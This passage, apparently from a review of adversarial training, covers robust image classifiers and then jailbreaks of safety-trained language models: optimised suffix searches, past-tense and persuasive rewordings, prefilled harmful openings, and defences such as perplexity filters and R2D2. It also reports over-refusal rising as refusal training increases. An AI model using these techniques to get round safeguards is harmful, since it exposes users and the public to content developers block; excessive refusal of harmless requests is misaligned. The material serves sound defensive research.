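An ordinary training update takes one forward pass, which computes the network's output and its loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Each PGD step adds another pair of passes, so an update with $K$ attack steps takes about $K+1$ pairs. This comes to eight for the CIFAR-10 network, and Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that training it took about four days on a single graphics processor. The multiple is slightly lower in arithmetic operations. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that an update with ten attack steps takes nine times as many operations as an ordinary one.

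Shafahi and colleagues removed most of this extra computation by using each backward pass to update the network's parameters and the attack at the same time. A single backward pass can give the gradients for both the parameters and the pixels, but PGD training uses only the pixel gradient, to improve the attack, until the final step.

On its own this would give each picture only one attack step, so they train on the same batch $m$ times in a row, advancing the attack one step each time. To keep the total number of updates constant, they go through the dataset only $1/m$ as many times. When a new batch arrives, its attack starts from the changes left over from the previous batch, even though the pictures are different. This reuse makes sense because a single pattern of changes can fool a network on many pictures, as *SORA* (2026), a more recent study of low-compute adversarial training, notes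 in describing the method.

The table gives Shafahi and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10. The attack is PGD with 20 steps.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 minutes |
| Free, 2 repeats | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 minutes |
| Free, 8 repeats | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 minutes |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 minutes |

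With eight repeats, free training matched the robustness of PGD training in about a seventh of the time, and this result held when attacks were restarted from ten random points. The method also made adversarial training practical on the larger ImageNet photographs. Two earlier teams had used 53 and 128 graphics processors for this task. Shafahi and colleagues used four processors to train a network in two days, and it kept 40% accuracy under PGD attack.

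The method is "free" only relative to a slow baseline. Wong and colleagues observe that it still needed more than ten hours on CIFAR-10, where well-tuned ordinary training takes minutes. The reuse also depends on the network changing only slightly between repeats, so that the saved changes to the images remain close to the worst ones.

### Lost accuracy on ordinary pictures

Replacing ordinary training with PGD training lowered the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy (its accuracy on unaltered pictures) by about eight percentage points. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues measured how this loss grows with the size of the permitted change in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Each adversarially trained network in the table was trained and tested on changes of the same size. The ordinarily trained network scored 92.20% on unaltered pictures.

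| Largest pixel change | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | Under attack, adversarial training | Under attack, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

Mixing unaltered pictures into every batch recovered part of the lost clean accuracy but reduced robustness. At the largest size, it raised clean accuracy to 84.72% and lowered accuracy under attack to 37.56%.

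Tsipras and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, and they prove that it is for an artificial problem. The task is to guess a label $y$ that is +1 or −1. One feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each equal to $0.03y$ plus noise of standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to 0.01, a third of the signal, so the average gives the right label about 99.9% of the time.

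An attacker who may shift every feature by 0.06 can turn each average of $0.03y$ into $-0.03y$, which makes the accurate classifier wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same shift can't flip the strong feature, whose value is +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with error $\delta$ on ordinary inputs has accuracy of at most $19\delta$ under this attack, even with unlimited training data. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack.

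*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. Pictures of different classes that are close enough for a permitted change to confuse them are so rare that they do not appear in the standard test sets. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on those test sets should therefore be possible, which would mean that the trade-off comes from current training methods. This does not contradict the proof of a trade-off, which concerns one artificial distribution and provides little evidence about photographs. Developers who have to use existing methods still lose accuracy when they train for robustness.

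Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the trade-off into a setting that the developer can choose. They split the robust error into two parts: pictures that the classifier gets wrong without any attack, and pictures that it gets right but that lie within reach of a wrong label. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

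$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,\ell(m_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{x'\in N(x)}\ell(m_\theta(x),m_\theta(x'))\,\right]$$

The first term rewards correct labels on unaltered pictures. The second penalises any difference between the outputs on a picture and on its attacked version, whether or not the label is right. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the balance between them. On a modest CIFAR-10 network, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 and then to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% and then 81.7%, while accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 44.7% and then 50.6%. The step from 1 to 5 therefore lost 5.3 points of clean accuracy and gained 5.9 under attack.

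On the larger network that Mądry and colleagues had used, TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy under PGD attack and 84.9% on clean images. Zhang and colleagues measured 47.0% and 87.3% for plain PGD training. TRADES therefore gained almost ten points under attack and lost about two on clean images, which looked like a much better trade-off until other researchers examined where the gain came from.

### More data, and when to stop

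Adversarially trained networks also learn less from each example. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that a CIFAR-10 network labelled almost all its training pictures correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test pictures. It labelled about 87% of the test pictures correctly when they were unaltered. Much of its resistance to attack did not carry over to new pictures from the same source.

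They then proved that a gap of this kind can be unavoidable. In their main model, the two classes are overlapping clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, centred on opposite sides of the origin. They set the overlap so that a single labelled example is enough to build a classifier that is 99% accurate. To withstand changes of size $\epsilon$ to every coordinate, with $\epsilon$ above a small threshold, a learner needs a number of examples $n$ within these bounds:

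$$\frac{c}{\log d}\ \le\ \frac{n}{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}\ \le\ c'$$

The constants $c$ and $c'$ do not depend on $d$. At a fixed $\epsilon$, the number of examples grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions, so classifying pictures with four times as many pixels takes about twice as many examples. The lower bound holds for every learning method.

However, the number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the form of the data. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1. A linear classifier again needs far more examples to be robust, but one that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values needs no more than for ordinary learning. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, and the three surviving filters in Mądry and colleagues' network did something close to this rounding. Success on MNIST was therefore a poor guide to how hard it would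 be to make classifiers robust on photographs.

Training for longer doesn't make up for the missing data. In ordinary deep learning, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that test accuracy under attack peaks and then falls, while accuracy on attacked training pictures keeps rising. They called this *robust overfitting*. It is slower than catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse seen in one-step training, and it affects PGD training as well. The table gives accuracy under PGD at the best moment in training and averaged over the last five passes through the data. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

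| Dataset | Largest pixel change | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The best CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack, 56.8%, came from plain PGD training and is slightly higher than the 56.6% reported for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues trained with TRADES to the end, its accuracy under attack also fell, from a peak of 55.9% to 49.4%. They conclude that early stopping alone can match almost all the improvements that newer algorithms had claimed over plain PGD training. Both peak figures come from checkpoints chosen by their test set results, which inflates them somewhat, but this applies to both methods.

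Rice and colleagues tried the usual remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large parameters or blanking out parts of the pictures, but none worked better than stopping training early. Adding unlabelled pictures to the training data sometimes worked better, as one would expect if the problem is a shortage of data.

### Changes outside the perturbation set

All the results so far are for attacks that limit how much any single pixel may change. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network on changes of up to 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply just above that size. Attackers can also alter the picture in other ways. They can rotate it slightly, or make large changes to a few pixels, which calls for a limit on the total change instead of the largest one.

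Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem to show that robustness to one kind of change can rule out robustness to another. The classifier that relied on the one strong feature was safe when every feature could move by 0.06. It fails when the attacker can instead make changes totalling 2, divided among the features in any way, because applying the whole change to the strong feature turns +1 into −1. The classifier that averages the 10,000 weak features is barely affected by a total change of 2, but a shift of 0.06 in every feature defeats it. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, averaged over the two attacks, no classifier has an error rate below one half, the same rate as always giving the same answer. They prove a nearly identical result for small pixel changes combined with rotations and shifts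 of the picture.

The loss of accuracy was smaller on real pictures. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on several kinds of change together, using either all the attacked versions of each picture or only the most damaging one. The error rates of these networks were usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those of networks trained and tested on a single kind. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting their attacks from several points, so the true accuracies could be lower.

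On MNIST, separate networks can each resist one of three kinds of change to a picture, limited by the largest pixel change, the total change, or the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures. A single network trained on all three reached only about 50% accuracy. It had learned to resist the first kind, but gradient masking made it only appear to resist the other two. Attacks that used no gradients exposed this and cut its accuracy to 52%.

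Masking can therefore appear even when training uses a strong iterative attack, which researchers had thought unlikely. The finding also casts doubt on Mądry and colleagues' report that their MNIST network resisted changes limited by straight-line distance, which it had not trained on. Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained with a limit on the largest change to any pixel tend to mask their gradients against other kinds of attack, so the MNIST network was probably less resistant to those changes than it appeared.

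An attacker can also combine kinds of perturbation, for instance a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes. Networks trained on both kinds separately lost further accuracy to such mixtures, so training on each type of perturbation does not cover their combinations.

Nobody can train a model on a type of change that nobody has thought of. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested defences on ImageNet pictures using attacks the defences had not met in training, including four new ones, and found that existing defences gave little robustness against them. A later benchmark by Dai and colleagues had a similar result. It tested 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths each, and according to *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, worst-case accuracy fell below random guessing. How low worst-case accuracy falls depends on how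 large the strongest changes are, but none of the models in these tests had gained a general defence as a by-product of training on one perturbation set.

### Image robustness today

Most researchers now measure progress on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four search methods. AutoAttack searches for new inputs against each model, so it is much harder to pass than a test with fixed inputs. Nobody adapts it to each defence, however, and the organisers invite adaptive attacks, especially on entries that look overrated. According to *Auto-ART*, an early re-evaluation of more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack found many whose published robustness was more than ten percentage points too high.

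In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues set a robustness record on CIFAR-10. Their network labelled 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 73.71% when AutoAttack could change each pixel by up to 8. The previous record under attack was 71.07%. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' network had scored 87.3% on unaltered pictures and 45.8% against a weaker attack. Both scores have risen since then, so the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not fixed at the level early methods suggested. A trade-off remains, since the best ordinary classifiers score close to 100% on unaltered pictures.

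Much of the improvement came from data, which is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' analysis. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, and Bartoldson and colleagues added 300 million artificial ones made by an image generator. They also trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of data to learn how to divide a computing budget between network size and data. Earlier record holders had used networks too large for the number of pictures they trained on. A network less than a third the size of the previous leading method's did about one point better with the same computing budget.

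New entries seem to have slowed since then. The RobustBench snapshot that *VanillaBench* (2026) analyses contains 98 CIFAR-10 models tested under this limit, all published between 2018 and 2024. On ImageNet, accuracy is lower even though the standard test halves the permitted change to 4. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested several RobustBench models on 1,000 photographs. A network from 2020 scored 70.5% on unaltered photographs and 40.0% under AutoAttack, and one from 2023 scored 75.0% and 53.6%.

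Bartoldson and colleagues also used their measurements to predict that, with more computing power, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will climb slowly and level off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their record network took more than $10^{21}$ operations. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, but even a large error would leave the target out of practical reach without better algorithms.

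To see why accuracy might stop at 90%, three members of the team tried to label the 2,629 attacked test pictures that had fooled their network, and they often failed too. Assuming people would label all the other pictures correctly, human accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had made it look like another class. At this size of change, the assumption that a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat sometimes fails, and a reasonable answer from the network then counts as an error.

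The three raters were a small sample from one research team, and they judged pictures designed to fool the network rather than people. Even so, invalid pictures explain only part of the shortfall. Removing the 727 invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy under attack to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

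## Safety training meets optimised text, 2022 to 2024

### Refusal training and red teams

By 2022, researchers working on image classifiers knew that training on a fixed collection of attacks gave little protection against other attacks. Developers of language models still relied on such collections, partly because nobody had a reliable way to search automatically for damaging text.

Safety training combined examples of refusing harmful requests with preference training, which rewards the replies graders prefer. Some of the harmful requests came from red teams, whose job is to make a model misbehave. When a red team found a weakness, developers trained against it, as Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt describe in *Jailbroken* (2023). The approach worked well on direct requests. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

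Training a model on attacks that people find by hand is a slow form of adversarial training. People attack one version of the model, and the developers then train on what they found. This happens for only a few rounds, whereas PGD training runs a new search for attacks before every update.

### A classifier trained on failures people found

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, measured how much such rounds help on a harmless task. One language model adds a sentence to a story, and a second model, a classifier, should reject any continuation in which a character gets hurt. The classifier fails when it accepts such a continuation.

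The team trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, then added examples from three rounds of attacks. In the first, contractors tried to write injuries that the classifier scored as safe, which gave 1,492 training examples. In the second, a language model paraphrased those examples, and the team kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier scored as safe. For the third, the team built a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each lowered the score. Contractors using the tool were carrying out an optimised search, with a program proposing the steps, and they produced another 4,904 examples. Labellers found injuries in 46% of the new examples written unaided, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the examples written with the tool, and the classifier had been right to score the rest as safe.

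Without the tool, contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the first classifier and 44 minutes in the last, compared with 13 and 26 minutes with the tool. Failures found in the last classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so the training had probably removed old weaknesses without adding many new ones.

A test on random excerpts could not detect this improvement. Of 100,033 new excerpts, 2,447 contained injuries, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of these. All versions used a strict threshold that rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations without noticeably lowering the quality of the stories.

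Doubling the attacker's time is a real gain, but 26 minutes of a contractor's work is a low barrier when one failure could be catastrophic. The contractors' examples also tended to be borderline. The researchers found more blatant injuries when they attacked the classifiers using other tactics.

### Two explanations for jailbreaks

Ziegler and colleagues' classifier performed one narrow task, whereas chatbots have to be helpful as well as safe. Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests still answer some of them.

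The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. For example, the attacker can tell the model to open its reply with an agreeable phrase. The model has learnt to follow harmless instructions like this one, and a refusal would be very unlikely text after such an opening.

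The second is *mismatched generalisation*. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the training before it. A model may therefore understand a request in a form that safety training never included, and answer it as it would an ordinary request.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on 32 harmful requests that were the same as, or close to, ones OpenAI and Anthropic had used in red-teaming. Against GPT-4, the agreeable opening worked on 22% of the requests, and a neutral greeting in its place worked on 6%. Rules forbidding the usual wording of a refusal worked on 25%, and the same rules reversed worked on none. These are differences of a few requests, and the agreeable opening never worked against Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

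The evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from comparing models. When Wei and colleagues wrote the requests in a common computer encoding, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them because it had learnt to read the encoding but not to refuse requests written in it. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 3%, but mostly because it couldn't read the encoding, and 91% of its replies were too confused to classify.

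Their results for Claude v1.3 are a good example of a defence fitted to known attacks. The best role-play template from a public jailbreak-sharing site worked on 75% of requests against GPT-4 but on none against Claude, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. Claude even refused a harmless request in the same format. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded against each model. That result counts many tries per request, but single prompts combining several simple attacks also succeeded about 90% of the time on 317 further requests. An attack counted as successful if the model gave an on-topic answer, even an inaccurate one.

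Wei and colleagues could not see how the companies had trained their models, so their evidence for both explanations is indirect. They predicted that larger models would not solve either problem, because the conflict between objectives does not depend on size and a more capable model can interpret more forms of request that safety training has to cover.

### Automated search starts to work

People had written most of these attacks. In mid-2023, the programs that searched for damaging text were so weak that safety-trained models looked robust to them. Two published programs could each choose 30 tokens of the input, but they made Vicuna, a small open chatbot, produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases.

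Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested whether attacks on Vicuna had failed because the model was robust or because the attack programs were poor. They built test cases with known solutions by using brute force to find short texts that made GPT-2, an older and smaller model, produce a very unlikely next word. When both programs were given the same task, the better one solved 11% of the cases, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failure against Vicuna was therefore weak evidence that Vicuna was robust.

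Some language models also accept pictures, whose pixels an attacker can change smoothly. Carlini and colleagues used PGD to alter pictures given to several such open models, and the attack produced the toxic text they wanted every time. They conjectured that a better search over text would do the same.

About a month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) presented such an attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It searches for a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. It uses the gradient to shortlist promising token replacements, scores a batch of them exactly, keeps the best and repeats.

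A single string, optimised on 25 harmful requests, worked on 98% of 100 held-out requests against Vicuna and 84% against Llama 2 7B Chat. The best earlier method reached 35% on Llama 2. Strings optimised this way were mostly gibberish to a human reader.

Optimised strings also transferred between models, as adversarial images do. Zou and colleagues optimised strings on small open models and tried them on commercial ones with 388 requests. At least one of four strings worked on 86.6% of requests against GPT-3.5, 46.9% against GPT-4 and 2.1% against Claude 2. Without any attack, the rates were 1.8% for GPT-3.5 and 8.0% for GPT-4. Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's replies, which may explain why the OpenAI models were more vulnerable than Claude 2.

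### Twenty tokens

The open models in these tests choose from about 32,000 tokens, and Zou and colleagues' strings were 20 tokens long. Their search ran for 500 steps and scored 512 candidates at each. The number of possible strings and the number of candidates scored are:

$$32{,}000^{20}\approx 10^{90}\qquad\qquad 500\times512=256{,}000$$

The search therefore examines only about one string in $5\times10^{84}$, and it succeeds because the gradient guides it. If one string in a trillion ($10^{12}$) broke the model, about $10^{78}$ strings would work, but 256,000 random guesses would have only about one chance in four million of hitting any of them.

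The number of possible strings also limits what a developer can achieve by collecting attacks. A million optimised strings in the training data would cover about one in $10^{84}$ of the possibilities, so nearly all the protection would have to come from generalisation. A failed search for attacks is also weak evidence that none exist, because it leaves almost the whole space unexamined.

The search covers only a tiny part of the space, but it still takes far more computation than an attack on a picture. Mądry and colleagues used seven gradient steps per picture to train their CIFAR-10 network. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) estimated that existing text attacks needed five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in vision. Producing one string could take hours on several graphics processors,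 far too long for the inner loop of adversarial training.

### Jain and colleagues' first defences

Jain and colleagues therefore tried an approximation to adversarial training that needed less compute. They fine-tuned a small open model to follow instructions, and a fifth of the training examples were harmful prompts that a red team had written, each paired with a refusal. They then tested the model with Zou and colleagues' optimised strings.

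| Training | Success without attack | Success with optimised string |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions only | 95% | 96% |
| Red-team prompts mixed in from the start | 94% | 96% |
| Red-team prompts mixed in afterwards | 89% | 95% |

Training on the red-team prompts gave almost no protection against optimised strings, which fits the experience with images. But this is a weak test of generalisation, because the models had barely learnt to refuse plain harmful requests (middle column). When Jain and colleagues tried more forceful training, by also training the model away from the harmful answers, the model repeated the same token over and over, even after they reduced the share of harmful prompts.

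Filtering by perplexity looked more promising. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, and gibberish scores very high. Jain and colleagues set a threshold that let through every plain harmful request in their test set, and it still blocked 99% to 100% of the optimised strings. It also flagged 6% of ordinary requests. A stricter version that checked the text in short stretches flagged 9%, which they considered too many for a filter that rejects whatever it flags.

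They then adapted the attack to favour fluent text. With images, optimising for both the attack and the filter usually defeats the filter quickly. With text, the attack could get past the simple filter, but only about 20% of its strings passed the stricter one, and those were hardly more effective than no attack. Shorter strings did better. They succeeded 52% of the time on average before filtering, and about a third passed the stricter filter.

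Jain and colleagues concluded that filters might be more useful for text than they had been for images as long as searching for adversarial text stayed slow and clumsy, which they said could change. Their filter also detects only improbable text, so an attack in plain English would pass it.

### Refusals decided in the first few tokens

Zou and colleagues' search aimed only at the opening of the reply, yet the rest of the harmful answer usually followed. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explained why. A model writes its reply one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$ is a product:

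$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token of the reply and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Suppose the two factors are 0.5 and 0.8 before safety training, so their product is 0.4. Training can reduce the product to 0.0008 by cutting only the first factor, to 0.001. An attacker who restores the first factor to 0.5 then brings the product back to 0.4.

Qi and colleagues found that safety training does something close to this. They compared models' token-by-token predictions on harmful answers before and after safety training. The predictions differed greatly at the first few tokens and much less after that. When they forced a Llama 2 model without safety training to begin with a suitable refusal phrase, its rate of harmful replies dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they started the safety-trained version's reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, it went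 on to give harmful content in 42.1% of cases.

This comes from the training data. People who write example replies do not start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In preference training, the model gets feedback only on replies it produces itself, and once those nearly always open with a refusal, it gets hardly any feedback on what to do after it has started to comply. The training loss is low even though the dangerous behaviour remains a few tokens into the reply. One-step adversarial training of image classifiers left similar gaps.

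A model that has learnt to open with a refusal when a request looks familiar also generalises poorly, because it has little else to stop it from complying with a harmful request it doesn't recognise.

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 256 examples in which the reply often began harmfully and then turned into a refusal. When an attacker forced the first five tokens of the reply, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, with little loss of general quality. The success rate of Zou and colleagues' search fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. That search normally aims for an agreeable opening, which the new examples taught the model to recover from, so an attacker who aimed further into the reply might do better.

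### Plain rewordings

Two studies from 2024 make it hard to maintain that safety training works until someone optimises against it, although the evidence above fits that simple explanation.

Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, used language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to generate about 1,000 natural questions related to each of 100 harmful questions. They did not optimise the generated questions against the model under attack. For 82% of the harmful questions, at least one related question worked against GPT-4, compared with 41% for simple paraphrases.

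Newer models had clearly learnt to refuse the starting questions. GPT-4o answered none of them when asked once and 3% when asked 100 times, but for 89% of them, at least one of 1,000 related questions succeeded. This measure is generous because a single success is enough. On average, about 3.6% of the related questions worked, which is still far more common than the one-in-a-trillion failures that need a gradient to find.

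Defences that look for strange or fragile text did little to stop these questions, because they were written in ordinary English. On GPT-3.5, three such defences cut the success rate of Zou and colleagues' strings from 47% to between 0% and 15%. The natural questions succeeded 95% of the time without the defences and at least 82% of the time with them.

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) needed an even smaller change. They had GPT-3.5 reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests, 57% after one rewording and 88% within 20 rewordings. The last figure was 65% and 73% under two other automatic judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compliance rose from 0% to 53%. Rewording requests in the future tense worked less well, with compliance at 61% for GPT-4o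 and 5% for Claude.

GPT-4o had meanwhile become resistant to older optimised strings. Strings found on Vicuna with Zou and colleagues' method worked on 1% of requests, compared with 65% for rewording requests in the past tense, as scored by the same judge.

The gap was easy to close once someone knew about it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 394 past-tense requests paired with refusals, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary conversation, and tested it on held-out requests. They also measured over-refusal on harmless questions about similar topics.

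| Refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense success, 20 tries | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The fix also worked on new requests in the past tense, but the test did not cover other kinds of rewording. Refusals of harmless requests rose quickly between the two most lightly treated models.

### Is optimisation the problem?

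An ordinary image classifier does well on new pictures but fails when someone searches for a damaging change. A safety-trained model that complies with 57% of past-tense requests at the first attempt has a more basic problem, because its ordinary risk is high on a distribution only slightly different from its training data. A static test that included past-tense requests would have exposed this.

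These results involve some optimisation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion kept the best of 20 attempts, and someone had to discover that the past tense works, which is a kind of search over attack patterns. But the 57% figure is for a single attempt per request, and anyone can reuse the pattern.

Safety training in this period was therefore weak against both plain rewordings and optimised strings, which call for different remedies. Broader training data should help with rewordings, but it cannot cover $10^{90}$ strings. Training against a search may help with those strings and still leave a model open to plain rewordings. For example, R2D2, a model that its developers had trained against Zou and colleagues' search, complied with 98% of past-tense requests within 20 tries.

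### Newer models

Fixed templates now achieve very little against the best models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five judge models agreed. The templates disguised each request in six fixed ways, such as encoding it or adding role play. In a persuasion attack, another model rewrote each request once, without access to the replies. An adaptive search kept rewriting requests in response to the replies.

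| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row counts every template separately, while each search made several attempts per request. This difference does not fully explain the gap between templates and adaptive search, because the templates would have succeeded on only 1.0% of requests against Opus 4.8 even if every success had involved a different request. Fable 5.1 was tested with a different attacking model from the other two, so its higher figures may partly reflect a stronger attacker.

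Wei and colleagues' prediction about scale has partly come true. More capable models understand more kinds of disguised requests. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks and found that more capable models lost less accuracy than weaker ones when a jailbreak obscured the question. But Franco's results for encoded and disguised requests indicate that developers have extended their safeguards to many of these forms.

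Safety training accounts for only part of the improvement. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) introduces an attack that succeeded on 75% of 400 harmful requests against OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The attack was much less effective against the later GPT-5.6 Sol, though it still partly worked. The older attacks in the comparison either failed or never reached the model because a separate safeguard blocked them.

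Refusal may also still be shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current safety training that way, based largely on Qi and colleagues' work, and proposes that a model write a short assessment of the request before deciding whether to answer. In its tests, the effect of training was spread over the assessment instead of being concentrated in the first few tokens of a refusal.

The persuasion figures are the closest current equivalent to the plain rewordings of 2024. Against Fable 5.1, a single rewording without feedback did almost as well as the full adaptive search.

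## Moving the inner loop to language models: text, embeddings and activations

### A pool of attacks kept between updates

Jain and colleagues settled for a fixed set of red-team prompts because searching for new optimised strings before every update would have taken far too long. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found a way to run the search during training. Their paper, *HarmBench*, presents a benchmark that tests many language models with many jailbreak methods on the same harmful requests. They also used the benchmark to test their own defence, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2).

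R2D2 trains against Zou and colleagues' search, which took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor to produce a single string against a model with 7 billion parameters. To save time, the team borrowed the idea behind Shafahi and colleagues' "free" training of image classifiers. They kept each attack from one update to the next and improved it a little each time:

1. Build a pool of 180 test cases, each with an attack string and the agreeable opening that the search tries to get from the model.
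2. Before each update, draw 8 cases at random and run 5 steps of the search on each, against the current model.
3. Update the model on those 8 cases and on some ordinary conversations.
4. After every 50 updates, restart a fifth of the pool, so that the attacks stay varied.

The run had 500 updates of 8 cases each, so the model trained on 4,000 attacks. Producing each of them from scratch would have taken about 1,333 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor). The whole run, including the updates to the model, took 16 hours on eight processors:

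$$\frac{4{,}000\times 20\text{ minutes}}{60}\approx 1{,}333\text{ hours}\qquad\qquad 8\times16=128\text{ hours}$$

The attacks used in training are less optimised than the ones an attacker would use. Each case is selected about 22 times on average and so gets about 110 search steps over the run, and restarts reduce that further. Zou and colleagues ran their search for 500 steps. But the attacks in the pool keep changing along with the model, whereas Ge and colleagues, in concurrent work, renewed their attacks only four times during training.

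Each update lowers the sum of three losses:

$$-\log\left(1-p_\theta(t\mid x')\right)\;-\;\log p_\theta(r\mid x')\;+\;\ell_{\text{utility}}$$

Here $x'$ is the attacked request, $t$ is the agreeable opening and $r$ is a fixed refusal. The first term, the *away loss*, makes the agreeable opening less likely. It is 0.69 when that opening has a probability of 50% and 0.01 when the probability is 1%, so it has little effect once the opening is unlikely. The second term, the *toward loss*, makes the refusal more likely. The third term is the usual training loss on ordinary conversations, and it should stop the model from refusing everything.

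### What R2D2 learned to resist

Zou and colleagues' search succeeded against R2D2 in 5.9% of cases, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, previously the most robust models against this attack. Zephyr 7B, a chatbot with no safety training, is a fairer baseline because R2D2 uses the same base model and training code. The table gives attack success rates on the benchmark's test requests alone, where R2D2's rate is 6.3%.

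| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 67.8% | 15.0% | 0.6% |
| Zou and colleagues' search | 69.4% | 6.3% | 31.9% |
| Templates written by people | 66.5% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| Templates evolved by a program | 75.6% | 17.2% | 0.0% |
| Attacker model refining a prompt | 59.1% | 47.8% | 9.4% |
| Attacker model with a branching search | 67.8% | 61.9% | 9.1% |

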